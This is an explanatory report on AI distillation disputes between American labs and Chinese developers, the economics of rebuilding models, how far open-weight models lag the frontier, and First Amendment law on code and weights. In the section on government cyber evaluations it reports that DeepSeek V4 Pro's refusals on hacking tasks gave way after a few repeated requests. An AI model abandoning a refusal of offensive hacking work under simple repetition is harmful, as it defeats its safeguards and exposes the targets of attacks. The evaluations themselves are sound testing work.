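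A better recipe does not necessarily close the remaining gap. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports an experiment whose teacher was a system that calls a model between 3 and 85 times to solve one problem. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, had to match the quality of the teacher's solutions by itself. The teacher improved almost every time the researchers allowed it more calls, but the student showed no clear trend. Training beyond two passes through the data did not help, and letting the training adjust more of the student's weights helped only a little. A larger student, the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3, overtook the teacher. These models are tiny by current standards, but the result fits the R1 figures.

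Distillation also teaches reasoning less well than reinforcement learning does when the model already has a decent base. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the two methods on models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights and found that reinforcement learning raised reasoning accuracy more at every size. A developer can use both, and Lambert describes distillation as a way to get reinforcement learning started.

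### How much of China's progress it explains

Opinions on how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation range from most of it to very little. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, telling Reuters it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* describes a deliberate effort in Chinese research to copy step-by-step reasoning, which is the most expensive ability to build and the one where it considers the American lead clearest. That is good evidence of intent, but not of how much the effort achieved.

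Independent analysts tend to give distillation less credit. Beren's *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls it a "relatively sample efficient" way to start a model off on reasoning, but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that cutting off distillation completely would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent labs more than large companies with plenty of their own data.

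The disclosed numbers support the sceptics in DeepSeek's case. Lambert calls its 150,000 exchanges negligible for a model of that size, and at 2,000 tokens each they would be less than a tenth of the data that DeepSeek used to train its own R1 students. But MiniMax had 13 million exchanges, and Lambert thinks the combined total could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of training. Anthropic could count only the Claude accounts it found, so the companies may have collected more elsewhere.

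In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argues that distillation's effect is shrinking. Distillation contributes most to the first examples developers use after pre-training, and reinforcement learning now accounts for more of the final performance than it used to. He also reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that developers of open reasoning models have struggled to switch to stronger teachers. He thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced Kimi K3, although earlier Claude models might have.

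Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a middle position in a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that distillation cannot give China abilities equal or superior to those of the United States, but can bring it "to within a few months" of the American frontier. The first claim is true of a follower that only distils, since it has to wait for its teacher to exist, but a student can sometimes surpass its teacher. Lambert recalls a time when Claude Sonnet was ahead of Opus, the larger model from which he says Anthropic had distilled it, and the larger Qwen student also passed its teacher. A company with enough compute to build on what it copied might do the same, but compute would then be the deciding factor.

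### Whether it is theft

Nobody in the dispute objects to distillation as such. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" and says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. It objects to companies that open fraudulent accounts and break its terms to train a competitor.

The July letter that Nvidia and Microsoft promoted describes distillation as part of a long tradition of learning from existing technology, and calls for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful extraction. Amodei said he agreed with that part. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories and noted that OpenAI joined late. The Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* observed that OpenAI had itself accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in breach of its terms.

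Some American investors and commentators want American companies to be allowed to distil one another's models. Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox* objects that these companies may learn from Chinese open models but not from GPT or Claude. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used text from Kimi K2.5, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot, for an early stage of training its Inkling model. If Moonshot had learned from Claude, as Anthropic claims, Inkling may have picked up some of Claude's habits. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Willison (2026) quotes, proposes a law that would ban terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies, and make collecting training data fair use.

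AI companies trained their models on other people's writing without asking, so Thompson's proposal has the merit of treating both kinds of copying alike. But companies would have less reason to build an expensive model if any domestic rival could lawfully train on its answers the day it came out. They would probably keep their best models for themselves or for selected customers.

In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert objects more narrowly to the phrase "distillation attack". He wants the United States to stop Chinese companies from abusing APIs, but thinks the phrase will discredit a technique that academics and small companies need. Terms of service have long forbidden customers from using a model's answers to build competing models, and he knows of no action against a smaller developer for breaking those terms.

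### What providers can do about it

Anthropic says it has built tools to detect extraction and coordinated accounts, tightened verification for some kinds of customer, and begun sharing information with other laboratories and cloud companies. It is also working on changes that would make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA likewise recommends subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, according to AFCEA.

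Another defence is to hide the model's reasoning. In *The Distillation Game*, the small student learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full text, but still a useful amount. It generally learned even less from answers without any reasoning, which are also less useful to customers who want to check the work. Toner (2026), a policy researcher, told senators in April that companies face this kind of trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping their products easy to use.

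Experiments in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* suggest that a defence that works against distillation alone may fail once the student model is trained further. A provider can't take back answers it has already delivered, even if it closes the account. It also has little control over where legitimate customers' conversations end up, a problem that Tom's Hardware also describes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

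A developer can avoid the problem by not selling access, or by selling it only to a few customers it knows well. That works for a model as risky as Mythos. Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will soon give up its API business, and without customers a company can't pay for the next training run.

### What governments did in 2026

On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The Act would require the government to assess extraction campaigns, publish a list of those responsible, and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". He conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the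 original", Asia Times reported. Lawfare's commentators did not expect the White House plan to frighten Chinese laboratories. TechRadar reported that the State Department also asked its diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments.

In July, American officials raised their complaint with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. According to a US official who spoke to Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no commitments. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List, a trade blacklist, would be "on the table" for covert campaigns that amounted to theft. An interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek to that list in 2025, but the Commerce Department had held off on doing so because the administration was trying to avoid escalating tensions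 with Beijing.

On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. According to CyberScoop, the agencies took the scale of the extraction as a sign that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy. The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and promised countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state-owned Global Times, quote a spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use.

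Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urged policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before restricting it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, saw more urgency, arguing that Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of American models they distil, just as AI may be about to speed up AI research.

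In mid-November Reuters reported that distillation was still not illegal. On 16 November Washington announced further restrictions on chip sales to China, which would limit the compute available for training a student model. Beijing was encouraging its manufacturers to use distillation to make AI cheaper. Chinese developers had asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its answers begins.

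## How fast the cost of rebuilding falls and how long a lead lasts

A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $139 million today, but rebuilding the resulting model will cost less over time. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, as engineers find better architectures, cleaner data and more efficient training methods. Hardware price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, also usually rises as companies design better chips. The weights a developer guards therefore lose value, at a rate that depends on who wants to rebuild the model.

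### A formula for the falling cost

Suppose that every year algorithmic progress divides the number of operations a model needs by a, and better hardware divides the price of each operation by h. After t years the training run needs 1/a^t as many operations at 1/h^t of the price. If it costs C0 today, it will then cost

C(t) = C0 ÷ (a × h)^t

With C0 = $139 million, a = 3 and h = 1.4, the cost falls 4.2-fold a year and reaches about $7.9 million after two years. With a = 6, it falls 8.4-fold a year and reaches about $2 million after two years.

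Solving the formula for t gives the time a group with a budget of B dollars has to wait: t = ln(C0 ÷ B) ÷ ln(a × h). For a group with $5 million, that is 2.3 years at a = 3 and 1.6 years at a = 6. The table below keeps h at 1.4, roughly the long-run trend for new AI chips, and varies a across the range researchers have proposed.

| Algorithmic progress per year (a) | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Wait until it costs $5 million |
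|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | $99 million | $71 million | 9.9 years |
| 3 | $33 million | $7.9 million | 2.3 years |
| 6 | $17 million | $2.0 million | 1.6 years |
| 16 | $6.2 million | $280,000 | 13 months |
| 60 | $1.7 million | $20,000 | 9 months |

Outsiders will usually pay more than this. C0 covers only the final training run, and Denain and Wu found that such runs use a minority of a developer's research compute. The value of a is also an industry average, and outsiders who cannot see the leading laboratories' unpublished techniques will improve more slowly.

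The hardware term can also push the cost up. H100 rents rose enough between October 2025 and March 2026 that a dollar bought 28% fewer operations. If rents rose that much over a full year while a stayed at 3, the $139 million run would cost $64 million at the end of the year instead of $33 million.

### Threefold, sixfold or sixtyfold

The best-known estimate of a comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which uses over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predicted the words in two standard collections of text. The paper fits a curve for how prediction error falls as training compute rises, then measures how far the curve shifted each year, meaning how much extra compute an older method would need to match a newer one. The compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, so it fell by a factor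 of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year. The paper's range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, corresponds to a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year.

That measurement covers only past progress in how well models predict text. It leaves out post-training, which has since become a large source of improvement in reasoning. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated the rate at about sixfold a year, with a range of 1 to 50. A value of 1 would mean no progress, so the rate is close to unknown. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, estimated 16- to 60-fold a year for "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a level someone else has already reached.

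Epoch AI publishes a list of models that helps explain such high numbers. It gives training compute, where Epoch AI can estimate it, and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Each row below pairs a closed-weight model with a later open-weight model that scored at least as high.

| Closed-weight model | Later open-weight model | Less compute by | Time between | Implied fall per year |
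|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024, 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.4-fold | 21 months | 2.8-fold |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025, 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025, 4.2 × 10^24 | 7.9-fold | 8 months | 19-fold |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025, 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | DeepSeek-R1 (updated version), May 2025, 4.0 × 10^24 | 8.3-fold | 3 months | about 4,000-fold |

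Training did not become 4,000 times cheaper in 2025. Anthropic and DeepSeek probably knew much the same things that spring, and either DeepSeek trained more economically or Anthropic used part of its compute on abilities that the index does not cover. Converting a three-month comparison into a yearly rate greatly magnifies such a difference between companies. Over 21 months the difference matters much less, and the result agrees with Ho and colleagues.

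Catch-up rates also include what the follower learned from the leader by reading its papers or training on its model's answers. Those advantages should be counted when estimating how soon a rival will have an equivalent model. But the rates apply to a rival with a good laboratory and access to the leader's product, so I would not use the figure of 60 for a team starting from public papers.

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and colleagues at MIT found that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score fell about five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and price competition, they attributed a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms. This is close to the figure for training, which is somewhat reassuring, although the two could easily diverge.

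### The frontier gets dearer

These figures are all for repeating an old result. The newest result costs more every year, because the leading developers use better methods to train bigger models rather than to spend less. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If hardware performance per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year, five times the operations cost about 3.6 times as much, which is close to the 3.5-fold yearly rise in the cost of frontier training. If the $139 million run were the frontier today, the frontier run two years from now would cost about $1.7 billion, while repeating today's result would by then cost between $2 million and $8 million.

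Company budgets have climbed too. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 its spending had reached an annual rate of close to $40 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

A follower can therefore make rapid progress and still never draw level. Take a leader and a follower with equally good methods, and let the follower train with k times less compute. The leader's effective compute, meaning its operations multiplied by how efficiently it uses them, grows by a factor of 5 × a each year. The follower stands where the leader stood L years ago, where (5a)^L = k, so

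L = ln k ÷ ln(5a)

With a = 3 and a fivefold shortage of compute, L = ln 5 ÷ ln 15 = 0.59 years, or about seven months. A 25-fold shortage gives 14 months. Large differences in spending produce only modest differences in time because the leader advances so fast.

Chinese developers offer a fair test of the formula. The largest Chinese models released by October 2026 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the compute that xAI used for Grok 4, but they came much closer in ability than that suggests. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate and scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150.0 and took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about eleven times as much, though Epoch AI marks that estimate as speculative. The formula predicts a lag of about 11 months with that shortage of compute.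 Either Moonshot used compute better than the formula assumes, or it had help from the leaders, or the estimate for GPT-5 is too high.

### Measuring how far behind the open models are

Several organisations have directly measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed-weight ones. Each finds the closed-weight model that the best open-weight model can match and counts the months between the two releases, but they define a match differently.

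Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest index score and found the last date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it resampled its benchmark results many times and treated the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Under a stricter test, which required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag was six months. The more lenient test gave an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

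The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, compares models using a method from the theory of school tests. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results at once, so it can compare models on one scale even if they have not all attempted the same tasks. On its reporting scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap is a 14-fold difference in the odds, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

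CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own results put it level with models two months older. The results differ because the tests differed. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included two that developers could not have seen in full. On a public set of competition mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

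Two months later the gap was smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. On hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model's hacking skill and reached a similar result. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as breaking into a website or finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.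 AISI trusts the network result less because it has few such networks and a model can stall on a long attack for reasons unrelated to hacking skill.

| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026, many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields including private tests | about 8 months |
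| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |

In AISI's tests, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. So a few months after a company starts selling an ability at a high price, others can get much of it for less, with weaker safeguards. AISI reported that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a task, asking again a few times was enough to get it to comply.

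### Which figure to trust

I lean towards the higher figures for general ability. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, probably because, as Epoch AI suggests, developers of open-weight models tune harder for the public tests. Epoch's own figures also hint at a longer lag. The average gap in early 2026 was 8 index points, and OpenAI took more than eight months to gain that much between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

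Some methods also measure something narrower than they seem to. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found in June 2026 that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, while Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. The 3.4 months are how long GLM-5.2 took to match the earlier model's score, which doesn't show how long the next nine points will take.

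Lags have also varied over time. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compared models on a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It found that Meta's open-weight Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4, whereas DeepSeek-R1 appeared four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, the first of the new reasoning models.

Kimi K3 shows the risk of reading too much into one release. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that US officials and executives had been reassured by estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, until K3 beat the best American models at one kind of coding test. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) noted that K3 ranked third in the world on a general index in July but ninth by mid-September, because American companies had released newer models. In *On Kimi K3*, the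 blogger thezvi guessed that it was six months behind overall, and at least four, adding that "the months are denser now". If the frontier moves faster, a six-month lag means a larger difference in ability than it used to.

K3 trailed the best models at hacking by more than its rank suggested. The two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 did not take full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The strongest American models did so in 20 on average. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But in one of ten attempts it completed the whole attack, which until recently only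 a handful of closed models had done. Unlike most real company networks, the simulated one had no defenders on duty.

The newest figures point to a longer lag. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate of four months by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* said Chinese models might fall nine months behind, because Washington had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. Z.ai had reportedly delayed its next releases for lack of chips. The nine-month figure is a forecast, and forecasts of Chinese failure have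 had a poor record since DeepSeek-R1.

### What goes into a lag

A six-month lag is the sum of several largely unrelated delays, though people often treat it as the time it takes to rebuild a frontier model.

Some of China's progress is independent work, since Chinese companies employ good engineers and have trained large models of their own. Some comes from distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, a stronger claim than most independent analysts make. Published research also helps followers avoid some failed experiments.

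The last part is the decision to publish the weights, which companies do not always make. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models but sold Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only as hosted services, according to Epoch AI's list. Moonshot could likewise have sold only hosted access to K3. The measured lag reflects these decisions only through the date on which weights are published.

If the open developers stopped publishing, the lag would grow by a month every month. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Closed models had first passed that score in November 2025, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If K2.6 had been the last open-weight model, the public would have been a year behind by November 2026 and would be two years behind by November 2027. The export licences that China's Ministry of Commerce proposed in October could have a similar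 effect, at least for the most capable Chinese models.

Publishing weights also lets poorer groups catch up sooner. A group with $5 million would have to wait roughly two years before it could afford to repeat a 10^26-operation training run, and it would still lack the experience to do it well. If a rich follower catches up within six months and publishes its weights, the same group waits only six months and pays only for a few rented servers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the frontier within a year. So the cost of rebuilding protects secret weights from most of the world only until a capable follower publishes its own.

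### What a delay gives a defender

AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when people with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before everyone else has equally good tools. How much they can do in that time depends less on the length of the lag than on how fast fixes reach the machines that need them.

Web browsers are at the fast end. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks, at about $1,000 each, for six Firefox releases by reading security fixes that Mozilla had published in the source code but not yet sent to users. Four months with a strong closed model would let Mozilla find many of Firefox's flaws first and deliver fixes sooner after publishing them. Most Firefox users would then get the fixes automatically within days.

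A large company that tests every update before installing it on thousands of machines might need most of eight months to do the same. A hospital whose scanners run software that the manufacturer no longer updates would spend most of those eight months getting funding approved to replace them. Replacing the scanners could easily take 24 months.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to put rough numbers on this. A developer gives selected defenders early access and publishes the model after a delay τ. Meanwhile a capable attacker keeps looking for a substitute, by stealing the weights, distilling the model, building one or waiting for a foreign release. The early access helps only if the defenders finish their repairs before the attacker finds a substitute and before publication. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ a year and attackers succeed at a rate of λ,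 the chance of finishing in time works out as

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^−(μ + λ)τ)

Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95, which means an attacker needs just over a year on average. He assumed this value rather than measuring it, so the table is useful only for comparing cases.

| Average time defenders need | 4-month delay | 8-month delay | 24-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (browser maker) | 91% | 93% | 93% |
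| 6 months (large company) | 42% | 58% | 68% |
| 18 months (hospital with old scanners) | 17% | 27% | 40% |

The browser maker gets almost all the benefit it can from the first four months of delay. The large company gains a lot when the delay grows from four months to eight, but less when it grows from eight months to two years, because by then the attacker has often found another way in. The hospital is more likely than not to lose even with two years' notice, and would do better to take the old scanners off the network.

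Commey's model also shows a weakness in the case for withholding AI models. A delay affects only people who can't get a comparable model another way. In Commey's baseline, ordinary defenders need about 1.4 years to find a substitute, longer than capable attackers do. Unless someone gives these defenders early access, withholding the model leaves them behind the attackers it is meant to protect them from. Commey adds that this does not settle whether to publish, since publication also gives the model to casual criminals who would never have found a substitute. I think that is right, and it makes the choice of who gets early access at least as important as the length of the delay.

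A browser maker could say how large a lead it needs, because it knows how long its repairs take. Policymakers have been vaguer about what a lead is for. Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow their own AI development. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to slow down safely, and nobody had a clear answer.

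## Whether the law protects weights as speech

Any American attempt to hold a lead by controlling weights may conflict with the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. If weights are expression, then requiring developers to get a licence before publishing them is a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. This argument is the legal form of the slogan about mathematics, and it applies whether or not a control would work.

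Lawyers distinguish between coverage, which is whether the First Amendment applies to an activity at all, and protection, which is whether it defeats a particular restriction on that activity. The First Amendment covers a protest march, for example, but a city may still keep the march off the motorway.

### The encryption cases

Federal appeals courts in the United States are called circuits. Most cover a region, and their rulings bind only the lower federal courts there. Three circuits ruled on computer code around the turn of the century. The Third Circuit later surveyed those rulings in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a case about files for printing guns.

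Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley when he devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it along with the source code, the version of a program that people write and read. EFF, the digital-rights group that represented him, says on its page *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* that the arms export rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence before publishing. The State Department refused permission, and he sued.

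Bernstein won by two votes to one in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to state their ideas precisely and let colleagues check them, much as mathematicians use equations, so the licensing scheme restrained speech. According to LexPlug's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, the scheme was unconstitutional because it gave officials boundless discretion and did not guarantee prompt decisions or judicial review. The majority expressed no opinion on object code, the machine-readable version compiled from source code. The dissenting judge saw encryption source code as a building tool, even if academics also learned from it.

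Less than five months later, the Ninth Circuit decided to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government then let Bernstein post his work, and the rehearing never took place. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes that the opinion has no legal force, although other courts have cited it widely.

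Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. They didn't strike down the export rules Junger had challenged, but told the trial judge to apply intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule survives if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burdens speech no more than necessary. The decision still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

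In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, for posting a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. They sued under a law against distributing such tools. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that whether code is speech depends on who receives it. A programmer who uses code to instruct a computer is never speaking in the constitutional sense, but one who shows code to another programmer is, even if it is object code. A program given to ordinary users might or might not be speech.

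Corley still lost because the law restricted his program for its ability to unlock DVDs, regardless of any ideas it conveyed, and the judges held that this restriction passed intermediate scrutiny. His case helps people who want to publish weights, since it shows that a file no ordinary person can read may count as speech. But it also shows that a court can recognize a file as speech and still uphold a ban on distributing it.

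### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working gun, including a single-shot plastic pistol without a serial number. In 2013 the State Department told the company to take its files down, under the arms export rules that Bernstein had fought. The company sued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit declined to suspend the restriction while the case continued. The government settled in 2018.

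That summer New Jersey's attorney general ordered the company to stop publishing the files for state residents. In November the legislature made it a crime to give residents without a manufacturer's licence digital instructions that could program a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued, then spent years arguing over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey.

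In February 2026 the Third Circuit unanimously rejected the argument that the First Amendment protects all computer code. The judges held that it can cover code, but not "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". They reasoned that laws against spreading ransomware would be suspect if every program were speech. They also rejected a comparison with musical scores, because they thought playing and composing music always express something, whereas a program can do a job without expressing anything.

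The judges said that courts should decide case by case, looking at the form of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it communicates. They didn't apply these factors to the gun files. The plaintiffs had not explained what each kind of file did and had turned down a chance to add the details, so the judges dismissed the case.

*In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier*, from the gun-control group Everytown Law, overstates the ruling, because the judges never decided whether the gun files were speech. In the Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs blamed "legal technicalities". That fairly describes how they lost, but the rule about functional code is not a technicality, and it now binds federal courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania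 and Delaware.

The court refused a rehearing in April (Knapp, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, 2026). In August the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the circuits now disagree (The Shooting Wire, *SAF Seeks Supreme Court Review in 3D Printing Lawsuit*, 2026). New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the Court requested a response, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026). The petition was still pending in early December. The justices may be reluctant to take the case because the complaint gives few details about the code they would have to discuss.

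### The case that weights are machine instructions

Rozenshtein had made a similar argument about weights two years before the gun ruling. He argues that the more the distribution of code resembles ordinary communication between people, the stronger its claim to be speech. Source code can qualify because programmers read it, but he thinks weights clearly don't, because they mostly serve as instructions to a machine. To illustrate, he prints the source code of a toy model next to its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can't tell what the weights mean by looking at them.

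He borrows a reply to *Junger* from another law professor, Orin Kerr. Letting someone take a new padlock apart may be the best way to explain it, but if that made the padlock speech, everything would be speech, because every object conveys information about itself.

Rozenshtein distinguishes weights from scientific data such as seismograph readings, which also mean little to the naked eye, because people mainly use weights to run a model and seldom as a description of anything. The Third Circuit made a related point with older cases about aeronautical charts. Courts have treated a chart as a product like a compass, despite all the information it contains, because pilots simply rely on it, but they treated a book about mushrooms as expression.

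No court has put the gun ruling's questions to weights. A rough attempt, with a published cipher for comparison, looks like this:

| Question | Source code of a cipher | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| What form does it take? | Text that programmers can read | Billions of numbers that nobody can read unaided |
| How do people use it? | They study it, check it and run it | Most run it, while some retrain or study it |
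| Who communicates with whom? | Programmers with each other and with computers | Mostly a developer with computers, sometimes researchers with each other |
| What is it for? | Explaining a method and encrypting messages | Producing answers |
| What does it communicate? | Every step of the cipher | Little directly, though the answers communicate a lot |

By this comparison, weights have a much weaker claim to speech protection than Bernstein's code did. The answers in the second and third rows could change with the facts of a case, such as whether the publisher is a researcher or a company with millions of users.

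### The case that they are speech

Some researchers communicate through weights. Interpretability researchers trace which parts of a model produce a particular behaviour, and they publish altered weights so that colleagues can check the result. They need software to make sense of the files, but under *Corley* a programmer can speak to another programmer even in object code. Kerr's padlock analogy partly answers this, since taking a thing apart doesn't make it speech. But the analogy is less convincing when a researcher has altered the weights to demonstrate a point and the recipients know what to look for. A licensing rule that exempted small research models would avoid much of the problem.

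Another reply is that source code is functional too. The judges in *Bernstein* refused to treat function as disqualifying, and those in *Junger* considered it only when deciding how strictly to review the rule. So the fact that weights are functional can't settle whether they are protected speech. The gun-file plaintiffs went further and said that their files were "mere information stores" that do nothing by themselves. A weights file also does nothing until a program loads it, but the same is true of a malicious program that nobody has opened, so the point proves very little.

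The law may also protect the choices that shape the weights and the outputs they produce. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects AI outputs because Americans have a right to receive information, and because companies make expressive choices when they select training data and shape a model's guardrails. He is writing about outputs, but those choices take effect through the weights. Bet On It's *LLMs and SCOTUS* reaches the extreme conclusion that if AI output is speech, almost all regulation of AI is illegal, though the post bets that the Supreme Court will side with the government. A reader replied that rules on safety testing and data protection regulate conduct, even when the result is text.

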